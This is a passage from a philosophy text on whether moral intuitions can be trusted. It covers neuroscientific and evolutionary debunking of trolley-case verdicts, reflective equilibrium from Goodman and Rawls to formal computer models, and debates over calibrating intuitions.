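Singer argues that for most of our evolutionary history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. We therefore developed strong emotional responses to violence of this kind. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until a century or two ago, so Switch doesn't provoke the same response. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. If that is what separates the two cases, philosophers have been wasting their time looking for a principle that justifies treating them differently.

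Greene's evidence came from brain-scanning experiments, which *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Selim Berker, 2009) describes in detail. Greene and his colleagues scanned two groups of nine people in a study published in 2001, and another 32 people in one published in 2004. Each person judged about sixty dilemmas, a third of which had nothing to do with morality. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the proposed act would seriously harm particular people by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. They classed Push as personal and a version of Switch in which the driver diverts the trolley as impersonal.

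Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, such as the amygdala, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. Greene concluded that emotion drives judgments like the usual verdict on Push, and that a more deliberate process, something like weighing costs and benefits, drives judgments in favour of saving the most lives.

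He also predicted that people who approved of acts like the push would answer slowly, because they had to overcome an emotional response. In the 2001 study, approving answers to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and disapproving ones 5.0. But the researchers had pooled the answers to very different questions. One was whether an architect may push an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him, and nearly everyone quickly answered no.

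Pooling answers from different dilemmas can create a difference in response time between approving and disapproving that doesn't exist within any one dilemma. Suppose ten people all reject the architect's plan in 3 seconds, then divide evenly over a hard dilemma, where all take 7 seconds. The five approving answers average 7 seconds, while the fifteen disapproving ones average (10 × 3 + 5 × 7)/15, or about 4.3 seconds.

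Greene's group later acknowledged that the difference was no longer reliable once they excluded cases like the architect's. Berker reports that an independent reanalysis in 2009 found that the data contradicted the prediction. Singer had relied on the slower answers as evidence that some people use reasoning to overcome their first reaction to Push.

The scans held up better, but what they showed became less clear. One area associated with emotion, the posterior cingulate, was more active when people accepted acts like the push. The definition of "personal", which Greene later called "clearly wrong", also failed to separate the cases properly. It included Drop, in which the agent only operates a trapdoor from a distance, and a case by Frances Kamm in which someone saves five people seated on a giant turntable by pushing it, which crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, though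 the agent creates a new threat by pushing.

In 2012 Guy Kahane and colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged moral cases, including some in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as telling a harmless lie. The differences in brain activity depended mostly on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian. This suggests that Greene's scans reflected the effort of giving an unpopular answer to Push more than anything distinctive about counting lives.

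By 2009 Greene's group had come to attribute verdicts on Push to the interaction of two factors, whether the agent intended the harm and whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force. This weakens the case for dismissing the verdict. Hardly anyone thinks muscular force matters morally in itself, but intention does matter under the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a version of Drop. If people still object when a lever knocks the victim off the bridge, a dislike of close-range violence can't be the whole explanation.

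### Berker's objection

Berker argues that even if Greene is right about the brain, it doesn't follow that we should distrust the verdict on Push. Emotions might be a good way of noticing what matters morally. They might instead work as unreliable shortcuts, but we can't show this the way psychologists do for shortcuts in arithmetic or probability. Psychologists know the right answers to those problems, whereas people disagree about the right answers in ethics. The verdict's evolutionary origin doesn't help Greene's case either, since the tendency to count lives presumably evolved too.

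Berker thinks a better argument would be that the verdict on Push responds to whether the harm is close and personal, that this is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore ignore the verdict. But the claim of irrelevance is a moral intuition, as Singer and Greene both accept. Given that intuition, the scans add nothing to the argument, which would be equally good if emotion had no part in the verdict or if the verdict had no evolutionary history.

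A defender of the verdict can use the same kind of argument against Singer. Someone who thinks it matters how a person dies, and not only how many die, can say that utilitarian judgment ignores something morally relevant. We then have to rely on the disputed intuitions to choose between the two sides.

Psychology can still help people correct their moral intuitions. If comparing Push and Drop shows that physical contact sways people's verdicts, someone who already thinks contact is irrelevant has a reason to adjust for it. A questionnaire can show this without brain imaging or an evolutionary explanation, but the finding helps only when people agree on what is irrelevant.

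The evolutionary story is more useful where it helps us identify what a response is for. Singer describes a study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people said it was wrong. Some mentioned inbreeding, remembered the contraception, and eventually said that they couldn't explain it but just knew. A natural explanation is that people evolved an aversion to incest because it produces unhealthy children, and that the aversion persists even when there can be no children. But calling the response a false alarm in this case assumes that harm to children was the only thing wrong with incest. Someone might think it is wrong for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may similarly object to cleaning a toilet with the national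 flag, which harms nobody but may be disrespectful.

### Does selective debunking spread?

If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit an intuition, Singer has to show that his own intuitions don't have one. He argues that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one differs from the verdict on Push because evolution gave us no general love of humanity. Competition between individuals and small groups mattered far more than competition between species. The judgment therefore looks more like an insight of reason. Singer compares it to an axiom of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view" of the universe. Singer later developed this argument with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They think the principle of impartial benevolence survives debunking because natural selection would have worked against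 it.

Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking is hard to limit to selected beliefs. Besides knowing that everyone's good counts equally, utilitarians need to know what is good. They usually start from the badness of pain, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Street gives the example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would be unlikely to survive and reproduce. If evolution discredits our preference for our own children, it seems to discredit our dislike of pain as well. Utilitarians would then be committed to promoting everyone's good equally without knowing what that good is.

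Singer could reply that we know pain is bad from feeling it, and that we don't know in the same way that our children matter more. That might be true, but the reply depends on trusting how pain seems to us, which is another intuition.

A judgment can also escape one bias and still be inaccurate. Street mentions the possible judgment that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Evolution wouldn't have favoured that judgment either, but this doesn't make it an insight of reason. At most, the lack of an evolutionary explanation for impartial benevolence removes one reason for doubting it.

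### Checking morality with morality

David Enoch, a realist, thinks moral beliefs could match moral truths without either causing the other. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. If survival is at least somewhat good, those beliefs will tend to be true, because acting on them promotes something good. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, since a third thing, survival, connects the beliefs with the truths.

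The obvious objection to Enoch is that he assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to show that we are good at finding moral truths. Street makes the same objection to David Copp. Copp thinks that moral truths concern what societies need, such as stability and cooperation, and that evolution would have made us reasonably good at judging this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street replies that Copp finds his theory plausible because he has an evolved mind. It would be different if God told us the moral truths, because we could then check our beliefs against them, as we can check a bathroom scale with a 20-kilogram weight.

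Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the complaint by considering what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and what follows if this is false. If it is true, evolution has steered us roughly in the right direction by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, we are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion. Skarsaune infers that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. But this doesn't tell us whether to trust our moral intuitions, just as knowing that a scale works if it is accurate doesn't tell its owner whether to trust it.

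Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunkers give us no good reason to think our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. To show that evolution has probably misled us, they have to compare the beliefs it gave us with the moral truth. If we may assume nothing about morality, we can't make that comparison, because for all we know morality consists in surviving and having children. If we may assume some of what we believe, such as that pain is bad and that children deserve care, then evolution seems to have led us fairly close to the truth.

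A debunker can instead make the weaker claim that we have no independent reason to think we are right. But we also can't show that our senses are reliable without using them, and few people conclude that we should stop trusting them. Vavova is right, then, that lacking an independent check doesn't show that we are mistaken.

Enoch's third-factor explanation does leave a shared bias undetected, however. Imagine again a species of reflective lions who think that killing another male's cubs is good. Their philosophers could give the same kind of explanation: evolution favoured males who valued killing cubs, killing cubs is good, and so evolution made lions good judges of morality. The lions would pass Enoch's test as easily as we do. Since every consistent set of evolved values can pass it, passing gives us little evidence about which set is correct. Comparing thermometers with touch was more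 informative because a disagreement could have exposed a fault in one of them.

### Mathematics and reasons for belief

Debunkers need to explain why their argument doesn't discredit everything else that evolved minds believe. They usually say that true beliefs about the physical world help people survive. Someone who sees two predators enter a cave and one come out is safer knowing that one is still inside, so it seems evolution would have favoured true beliefs about arithmetic.

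Justin Clarke-Doane argues that this defence of mathematics fails. Believing that two minus one is one helps the person outside the cave because a predator is still inside. That is a fact about predators, and we can state it using only logic, by saying that something went in and hasn't come out. The belief would therefore help even if numbers didn't exist. Clarke-Doane thinks that if Street's argument refutes realism about morality, a parallel argument threatens realism about mathematics.

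One could accept both conclusions, so the comparison doesn't prove that moral judgments are accurate. It also doesn't show that ethics and mathematics are equally easy to check. As Harman points out, physicists use mathematics to make predictions that could fail, and nothing comparable seems true of the judgment about the burning cat.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 class handout, records a related reply. Evolution has also influenced our judgments about what counts as a good reason for believing something. If the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. What we have reason to believe would then depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find absurd. Street thinks her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief. Realists who find the result absurd can take it as a sign that the dilemma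 proves too much.

### Reasoning that outgrows its origin

FitzPatrick questions the premise that evolution has influenced nearly all our moral beliefs. People have discovered truths of quantum theory and higher-dimensional topology with brains that evolved to help hunter-gatherers survive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that moral reasoning might similarly be a by-product of our general ability to think critically and use concepts such as "ought". Parfit's comparison with cheetahs also suggests that a general ability to respond to reasons might help people with problems well beyond those for which it evolved.

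Some moral beliefs seem hard to explain as products of natural selection. A few people think that we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers, or even that we should stop having children. Another example, from FitzPatrick, is the belief that human trafficking is wrong because it causes great suffering and violates its victims' rights. If these features do make trafficking wrong, a person who holds the belief for these reasons has recognised a moral truth. He argues that Street's claim that reflection uses contaminated tools doesn't refute this, because it assumes the pervasive evolutionary influence that is in dispute.

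This shifts some of the burden back to the debunker, but comparing moral reasoning to quantum theory is generous. Physicists outgrew their evolved intuitions partly by building instruments whose readings could contradict their expectations. A person who reasons about trafficking eventually reaches premises such as "suffering is bad" and has no instrument to test them with. Pure mathematics and philosophy are closer comparisons, although moral philosophers lack the agreement that mathematicians have about what counts as a proof.

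FitzPatrick also describes a theory by Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell that, if true, may make one evolved bias easier to detect than the others. They think humans evolved to become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of threat, such as disease or competition, and more inclusive when they feel safe. The whole species would share this bias, but it would vary with circumstances, so it wouldn't cancel out in every comparison. If *b*₁ is the bias of people who feel threatened and *b*₂ the bias of people who feel safe, their average judgments about outsiders should differ by *b*₁ − *b*₂. Researchers could measure that difference, though they would still need a moral argument to decide which group was closer to the truth.

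## How the method of reflective equilibrium works

To decide which of two conflicting moral judgments is mistaken, people usually argue from other moral judgments. Reflective equilibrium is a method for doing this. Many philosophers regard Nelson Goodman as its first clear advocate. He applied it to logic, which has a similar problem because nobody can check the rules of reasoning without reasoning.

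### Goodman on rules of inference

Suppose someone argues that all cats are mammals, that Rex is a mammal, and that Rex is therefore a cat. The argument is bad even if Rex is a cat, because no valid rule of logic allows it. To explain what makes a rule valid, some philosophers appealed to self-evident axioms and others to the nature of the human mind. Goodman's simpler answer, in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), was that a valid rule is one that fits the inferences people actually make and accept. We would drop a rule that allowed the argument about Rex as soon as we noticed that it also lets us infer that every dog is a cat.

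Goodman admitted that justifying rules by inferences and inferences by rules looks "flagrantly circular". He thought the circle was harmless because we can revise either one. We change a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. He called the agreement we end up with "the only justification needed for either".

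Goodman compared this to defining a word. A definition of "fish" has to cover most of what people call fish, but we may accept one that excludes whales. He applied the same method to predictions. It doesn't guarantee that they will come true, but he thought it was a mistake to demand a guarantee.

### Which judgments count

Rawls had already proposed a similar method for ethics, without yet calling it reflective equilibrium, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He started by choosing to use the judgments of competent judges. A competent judge is at least normally intelligent, knows the relevant facts, listens to reasons, tries to allow for personal prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as vividly as if they were the judge's own. Rawls left the judge's moral principles out of this definition because if people had to accept a certain principle to count as competent,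 their agreement with it would prove nothing.

Even a competent judge's verdict had to meet seven conditions. The judge had to have nothing to fear from the decision and nothing to gain. The case had to involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge had to have looked into the facts and given everyone a fair hearing. The judge had to feel certain. Competent judges had to reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. Finally, the judge could not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because such a verdict couldn't be a fair test of that principle.

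These conditions would exclude most of the judgments that psychologists have studied. Trolley cases are hypothetical, and many people who chose between the kidney patients changed their answers. The usual definition of a considered judgment comes from the shorter list that Rawls (1999) gives in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. That list does not exclude judgments about hypothetical cases or require agreement among judges.

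The next step is to find principles. In the *Outline*, Rawls looked for a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. Matching these verdicts was the first of four tests. The second was that competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the third was that the principles should settle difficult cases in a way that nearly all of these judges find acceptable. The fourth was whether a principle can lead judges to give up a judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame others for traits they couldn't have avoided. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

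Rawls thought it desirable, but not essential, to explain why a rejected judgment had seemed right, for instance by finding a factual mistake or a narrow bias behind it. He also expected individual quirks to cancel out when the judgments came from many people. Random errors do cancel out this way, but a bias that all the judges share would end up in the principles.

### Working from both ends

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. He calls this the original position. He argues that they would insist on equal basic rights and allow inequalities of wealth and power only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off.

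Rawls then compares the principles with judgments people already make. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, so any acceptable principles should agree with those convictions, which he calls "provisional fixed points". We are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so we may let the principles guide us on that question.

If the principles conflict with a firm conviction, we can either change the conviction or change the description of the original position so that people in it would choose different principles. Rawls gives no formula for deciding which to change. We go back and forth until principles and judgments agree, and he calls the result reflective equilibrium. It may not last, because a new case or argument can restart the process.

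Rawls compares the search for principles to writing a grammar. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is well formed without being able to state the rules, and a linguist tries to find rules that sort sentences the same way. But people who see an attractive theory of justice may change their initial judgments to fit it, and Rawls is looking for the theory that matches their judgments after this kind of reflection.

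### Narrow and wide equilibrium

How much people's judgments change depends partly on which alternatives they consider. In narrow reflective equilibrium, people consider only principles that already roughly match their judgments, and resolve a few inconsistencies. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Suppose someone thinks we owe far more to our families than to strangers. The narrow method would produce a principle of family loyalty. The wide method would also require the person to consider Singer's case for impartiality and the evolutionary explanation of family feeling, which might or might not lead them to give up the judgment.

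Rawls thinks moral philosophy should aim for wide reflective equilibrium. Taken literally, it requires people to consider every principle they might plausibly accept and every relevant argument, which nobody can do. Rawls settles for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals. In practice, then, the process stops when the principles and judgments agree and nobody has thought of a further objection.

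Norman Daniels gave the wide method a clearer structure in a 1979 paper, reprinted in *Justice and Justification* (1996). He described it as an attempt to make three sets of beliefs fit together:

1. considered moral judgments
2. moral principles
3. background theories, such as a theory of what a person is or of what morality does for a society

Background theories can help us choose between two sets of principles that fit the judgments equally well. Daniels hoped this would make it easier to choose between moral theories.

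Someone using this method may count the same evidence twice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person judges that nobody should be very badly off, which supports the principle that everyone should have enough. The person then defends the principle with two background theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. Together these theories support the principle. But if the person denies responsibility only because they think nobody should be very badly off, the theories add nothing to the original judgment.

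To prevent this, Daniels required background theories to have support at least partly independent of the judgments that the principles are meant to match. Without this independence constraint, he thought, a wide equilibrium would give the principles no more support than a narrow one. He also wanted to rule out principles that fit a set of judgments by accident, just as "every coin in my pocket is silver" might happen to be true today. Scientists distinguish laws from accidental patterns partly by whether they fit with other theories, and checking moral principles against background theories could help make the same distinction.

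D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to leave some judgments out of the first set so that they can use them to support a background theory. Carl Knight replied that this wouldn't work, because a judgment that supports the principles belongs to the first set whether or not anyone lists it there. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary. He argues that someone who invents background theories to suit their judgments isn't following the method, and that considering enough cases would expose accidental principles. But more cases help only if the accidental principle eventually implies a verdict the person rejects. If a bias affects all the judgments in the same way, a principle that reflects it may fit every new case too.

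### Disputes about the starting judgments

Philosophers also disagree about what to do with judgments people aren't sure of. Rawls sets them aside. Joseph Raz objected that this makes little sense if the aim is to describe someone's whole moral outlook, hesitations included. People will probably give up such judgments during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand.

Excluding tentative judgments could even make a person's outlook worse. Someone with firm far-right convictions might feel a faint, confused attraction to equality. A confidence filter would remove only that attraction, even though the person might have found good principles to support it on reflection. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that many tentative judgments might together outweigh one firm judgment. But if twenty tentative judgments all come from the same upbringing, they may be worth little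 more than one.

T. M. Scanlon defends a weaker filter on the practical ground that nobody has time to account for every judgment. David Lewis would admit any opinion, firm or not. Some philosophers want a stricter filter than Rawls's, admitting only judgments that are already justified. Most defenders of the method reject this because they think reflection is supposed to show which judgments are justified.

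Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's initial judgments deserve extra weight because they came first. Catherine Elgin thinks they deserve some. A set of beliefs may fit together only because someone has dropped whatever didn't fit, and requiring a reason for every change guards against this. DePaul gives initial judgments no priority, since reflection might convert a person to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche and leave little of the old one. Elgin also allows new considerations to overturn old commitments, so the two disagree only about whether the old ones deserve a slight advantage.

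### A formal model

Words like "fit" and "agree" leave it unclear whether someone should prefer a simple principle that conflicts with one judgment or a complicated principle that conflicts with none. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. Their model covers narrow equilibrium, although one can build fixed background theories into it.

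The model starts with a list of sentences about some topic, their denials, and the logical connections between them. A person's commitments are the sentences the person accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles, and its content is everything they imply. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

*Z* = α_A·*A* + α_S·*S* + α_F·*F*

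Here *A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* how systematic the theory is, and *F* how faithful the commitments are to those the person started with. The three weights add up to 1. Each measure has a maximum of 1:

*A* = 1 − (*D*/*N*)²

*S* = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)²

*F* = 1 − (*L*/*N*)²

*N* is the number of sentences on the list, not counting their denials. *D* goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. The theory has *k* principles, which imply *m* sentences, including the principles themselves. *L* is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments don't reduce *F*.

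The computer alternates between two steps. It keeps the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually, because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full equilibrium if it has the highest score of all possible combinations and the person accepts exactly what the theory implies.

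### Switch, Push and Drop in the model

Suppose someone who dislikes physical contact judges that it is permissible to act in Switch and Drop but wrong in Push. Two principles compete:

- **Numbers:** it is permissible to kill one person in order to save more.
- **Means:** as in the doctrine of double effect, this is permissible only if the death is a side effect.

Numbers permits acting in all three cases, so it conflicts only with the judgment about Push. Means permits acting only in Switch, so it conflicts only with the judgment about Drop.

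The five sentences on the list are the three verdicts and the two principles. Numbers contradicts one commitment, which adds 1 to *D*. It also implies Numbers itself and the falsity of Means, neither of which the person has accepted yet, and each adds 0.3. So *A* = 1 − (1.6/5)², or about 0.90, and the calculation for Means gives the same result. The person could also treat the three verdicts as three separate principles, which raises *A* to about 0.99 but lowers *S* from 1 to 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84.

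Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their own examples. With these weights, Numbers and Means tie for first place and the computer picks one at random. If it picks Numbers, the person then reconsiders Push. Accepting the push raises *A* to 1 and lowers *F* to 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, which increases the overall score because account has more weight than faithfulness. If the computer picks Means, the person keeps the verdict on Push and gives up the one on Drop.

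The table shows the final scores under three sets of weights, in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Theory | Final verdicts (Switch, Push, Drop) | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Permissible, permissible, permissible | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Means | Permissible, wrong, wrong | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Three separate principles | Permissible, wrong, permissible | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.992 |

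With the weights in the last column, being systematic counts for so little that the person does best to keep all three judgments and give up on a unifying principle. With the weights in the middle column, the process also ends with three separate principles, although Numbers and Means would both score higher. It gets stuck there because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, but not both. The person has already rejected Numbers and Means, and adopting either would require changing the theory and several commitments at once.

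If faithfulness has more weight than account, the person may adopt Numbers and still judge the push wrong. With weights of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, for example, this combination has the highest possible score, but it isn't a reflective equilibrium because the principle and the judgment contradict each other.

The result also depends on which principles are on the list. Suppose we add a third, Contact, which permits killing one person to save more unless the killer uses bare hands. It implies all three of the original judgments, so it gets a perfect score of 1 whatever the weights. Someone seeking wide equilibrium could still reject it, for instance because of a theory of responsibility on which touching the victim makes no difference. By Daniels's constraint, that theory would need support from something other than verdicts on these three cases.

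### Different people, different end points

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments, on a topic with seven sentences. The process reached the highest possible score in 95 percent of runs, and 75 percent of those were full equilibria, or about 71 percent of all runs. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent, or about 57 percent of all runs. In one of their examples, two rival principles fitted the starting commitments equally well, and a random choice decided between two equally good end points, as with Numbers and Means.

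Later simulations with the same model used thousands of randomly generated topics. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about three quarters led to only one. But when two starting points on the same topic each led to a single full equilibrium, it was the same one only about 27 percent of the time. The process did increase agreement, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7 percent to 31 percent. On a typical topic, hundreds of starting points led to about 22 equilibria. Even so, for every sentence on every topic tested in this way, at least one equilibrium included the sentence and another included its denial.

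In this model a person considers all the cases at once, but people usually consider them one at a time, and then the order can matter. Suppose Anna and Ben share the three judgments above, and each adopts whichever principle, Numbers or Means, fits the first two cases they consider, and keeps it. Anna considers Switch and Drop, adopts Numbers, and overrules her judgment about Push. Ben considers Switch and Push, adopts Means, and overrules his judgment about Drop. They now disagree about two of the three cases, although they began by agreeing about all of them. Real people might not even begin by agreeing, since judging Push first makes many of them less willing to accept Switch.

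In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated people who work through cases in this way. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how many features another case can differ in and still fall under the principle. If the central case is YYYY and the tolerance is one feature in four, the principle covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it by one feature. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the simulated person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, move the central case or change the tolerance.

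With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, leaving aside those in which a person accepts every case or none. In groups of ten who started with different principles, nearly everyone ended up with a different equilibrium. Groups agreed more when everyone started with the same principle, but they still tended to split. They split more when people had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict between an intuition and the principle was another chance to make a different choice. The groups came close to full agreement only when their members also shared things like the order of the cases and their usual way of dealing with conflicts.

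Some of this divergence comes from how Baumgaertner and Lassiter set up the simulation. Once the simulated people accept or reject a case, they never reconsider it, so early choices matter more than they would for someone who follows Rawls and revisits earlier judgments. They also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect discussion would bring their views closer together.

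Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium and whether the starting point affects where people end up, but he thought it useless to speculate. Lewis, whom Baumberger and Brun quote, expected more than one. He said that philosophers' common task is to find out "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination". A realist must conclude that either Anna or Ben is wrong about Push, even though both followed the method and neither has any inconsistency left.

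## Whether reflective equilibrium can calibrate moral intuitions

Anna and Ben can't settle their disagreement about Push by looking for more inconsistencies. We could test two bathroom scales that disagree by putting a known weight on both, but we have no equivalent test for Anna's and Ben's intuitions.

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) describes the method as ordinary scientific practice under a new name. Scientists also build a theory to fit their observations, dismiss awkward observations as noise when that is plausible, and revise the theory when it isn't. He thinks any authority reflective equilibrium has comes from this resemblance. But scientists can calibrate the instruments that produce their observations, and he doubts that philosophers can do the same with intuitions.

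### The standard nobody would need

According to Irikefe, Cummins sets four conditions for a standard that could calibrate philosophical intuitions:

1. It gives access to whatever the intuitions are about.
2. It doesn't come from the intuitions we want to check.
3. It doesn't come from anything else that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
4. It doesn't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees.

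The reason for the last condition is that a test everyone passes can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". He thinks only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could meet all four conditions, and we would have to accept it for virtues such as simplicity, not because it matched our intuitions. If we had such a theory of ethics, and it implied that the push is wrong, we could mark Anna's intuitions right or wrong. But we would have no reason to consult them, since the theory would answer any question we could put to her.

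Without such a theory, people can always explain away an intuition they dislike. Cummins suspects that philosophical intuitions come from tacit theories that are probably inaccurate. Ben can say that Anna approves of the push because she has absorbed a crude utilitarianism, and Anna can say that Ben disapproves because of something he heard in church. Neither can show that their own intuition has a better source.

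Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail these conditions too. An ophthalmologist tests a patient's eyes with a chart, but has to see the chart to know whether the patient has read it correctly. A colleague may have tested the ophthalmologist's eyes, but somebody had to test the colleague's, and the chain ends with a person whose eyes nobody has tested. Eyesight therefore fails the third condition. So does Galileo's telescope, since people knew the size and shape of the towers by looking at them. We do learn things by looking, so the condition is too strict.

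Brian Weatherson thinks intuition differs from perception because we can check sight against touch, but intuitions don't divide into separate senses. Irikefe replies that touch is uncalibrated too. This is another good reason to drop the third condition, but it doesn't make intuition as easy to check as sight. A stick half under water looks bent and feels straight, and we learn something from the conflict because water doesn't affect both senses in the same way. Physicists got from touch to thermometers by comparing uncertified sources with different faults. It is hard to think of anything that could correct a moral intuition the way touch corrects sight.

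### Checking part of the range

Cummins also assumes that the standard has to cover the whole subject. *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) rejects this assumption. Scientists often have a standard for only part of an instrument's range, and use a theory of the instrument to justify trusting it elsewhere. For example, someone who knows how much steel expands can check a steel ruler against known lengths at 20°C and then use it at 40°C. Weinberg and colleagues call this extrapolative calibration. It requires a part of the subject where we can already certify the answers, and a theory that connects that part to the rest. We could still learn something new from an intuition calibrated in this way.

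In ethics the certified part would probably have to consist of other intuitions, since Weinberg and colleagues see little prospect of an empirical science of the moral good. They consider several candidates and find none adequate. We might reasonably trust ordinary intuitions about easy cases, but we have no theory that extends this trust to the strange cases philosophers discuss. A theory of why we can trust clear and forceful intuitions, or intuitions formed after reflection, would apply to strange cases too, but nobody has certified either kind. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that philosophers currently have no good way to calibrate intuitions, though they may find one.

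People who share a moral intuition can still draw different principles from it. In 1972, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer inferred that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur drew a weaker principle from the same case, that we have to help only when it won't significantly reduce our own happiness or our family's.

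Both principles give the right verdict in the pond case, but they can disagree about whether someone must give their spare income to famine relief. Adding more agreed cases would eliminate some principles, but it can't decide between two that match all of them. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees can disagree at 50, and we need to know how the two fluids expand to tell which is accurate there.

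### Trusting everyday moral judgment

Irikefe thinks we already have the theory that Weinberg and colleagues find missing. He argues that people judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities they use in everyday life to tell whether a friend knows something, or whether an act is kind or cruel. These abilities should work normally as long as the case has what he calls mundane realism, meaning it could easily happen given the way the world is. Winning the lottery qualifies, although very unlikely, because only a few balls would have to fall differently, but a person splitting into two people doesn't, because human biology would have to be different.

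His best evidence concerns knowledge. A man rings a hospital, hears that a patient with his wife's name is there, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Most philosophers say that his belief is true but that he doesn't know it. In a 2017 study by Machery and colleagues across 23 countries and 17 languages, roughly 70 to 90 percent of people agreed with them. An earlier experiment with a similar case had found large differences between cultures, but later researchers couldn't reproduce them.

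Mundane realism is much less useful for picking out steady moral intuitions. Few philosophical cases are more mundane than the choice between two kidney patients, but people split almost evenly over it and reversed their own answers. Switch and Push also require no change in biology or physics, but changing the order of the cases turned a majority for diverting the trolley into a majority against it. Irikefe allows for such exceptions because he treats mundane realism as a rule of thumb that experiments can overrule. But these experiments can't detect a bias that everyone shares.

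It is also unclear what shows that our everyday moral judgments are reliable. If someone wrongly tells a friend that Mary knows when the train leaves, the friend may miss the train. Avner Baz, another critic of philosophers' use of cases, says that people who misjudge things in everyday life are liable to face practical consequences, while a philosopher with a wrong intuition faces only the opinions of other philosophers.

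Irikefe answers that reality doesn't correct everyday judgments very dependably. A survey asked almost 700 American adults to compare photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations. The space in Trump's photograph was clearly half empty, but 15 percent of his voters said that photograph showed more people, compared with 3 percent of non-voters. This shows that people can ignore a check on their judgments, but we can still look at the photographs and see that the 15 percent were wrong. Slave owners faced no check so obvious. Many of them thought slavery acceptable all their lives and prospered among neighbours who agreed.

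There is some evidence that everyday and philosophical moral judgments are connected. Irikefe cites a 2015 study in which Kahane and colleagues asked people about sacrificial dilemmas and about business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive who pads an expense account by about $3,000 a year. People who were more willing to sacrifice one person for several were also more lenient about the misconduct. The correlation was 0.25, so either set of answers accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. If we judge Push with the abilities we use in daily life, our verdict can draw on the insight in our daily moral judgments, but any bias in those judgments is likely to affect it too.

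### When agreement is evidence

We may not need to certify any intuition if many fallible ones support each other. Suppose someone has an intuition that the push is wrong and another in favour of a principle that implies this. Before considering either, we think the push is as likely to be wrong as not. Each intuition has a 70 percent chance of being right about the push, whatever the truth is, and their errors are independent.

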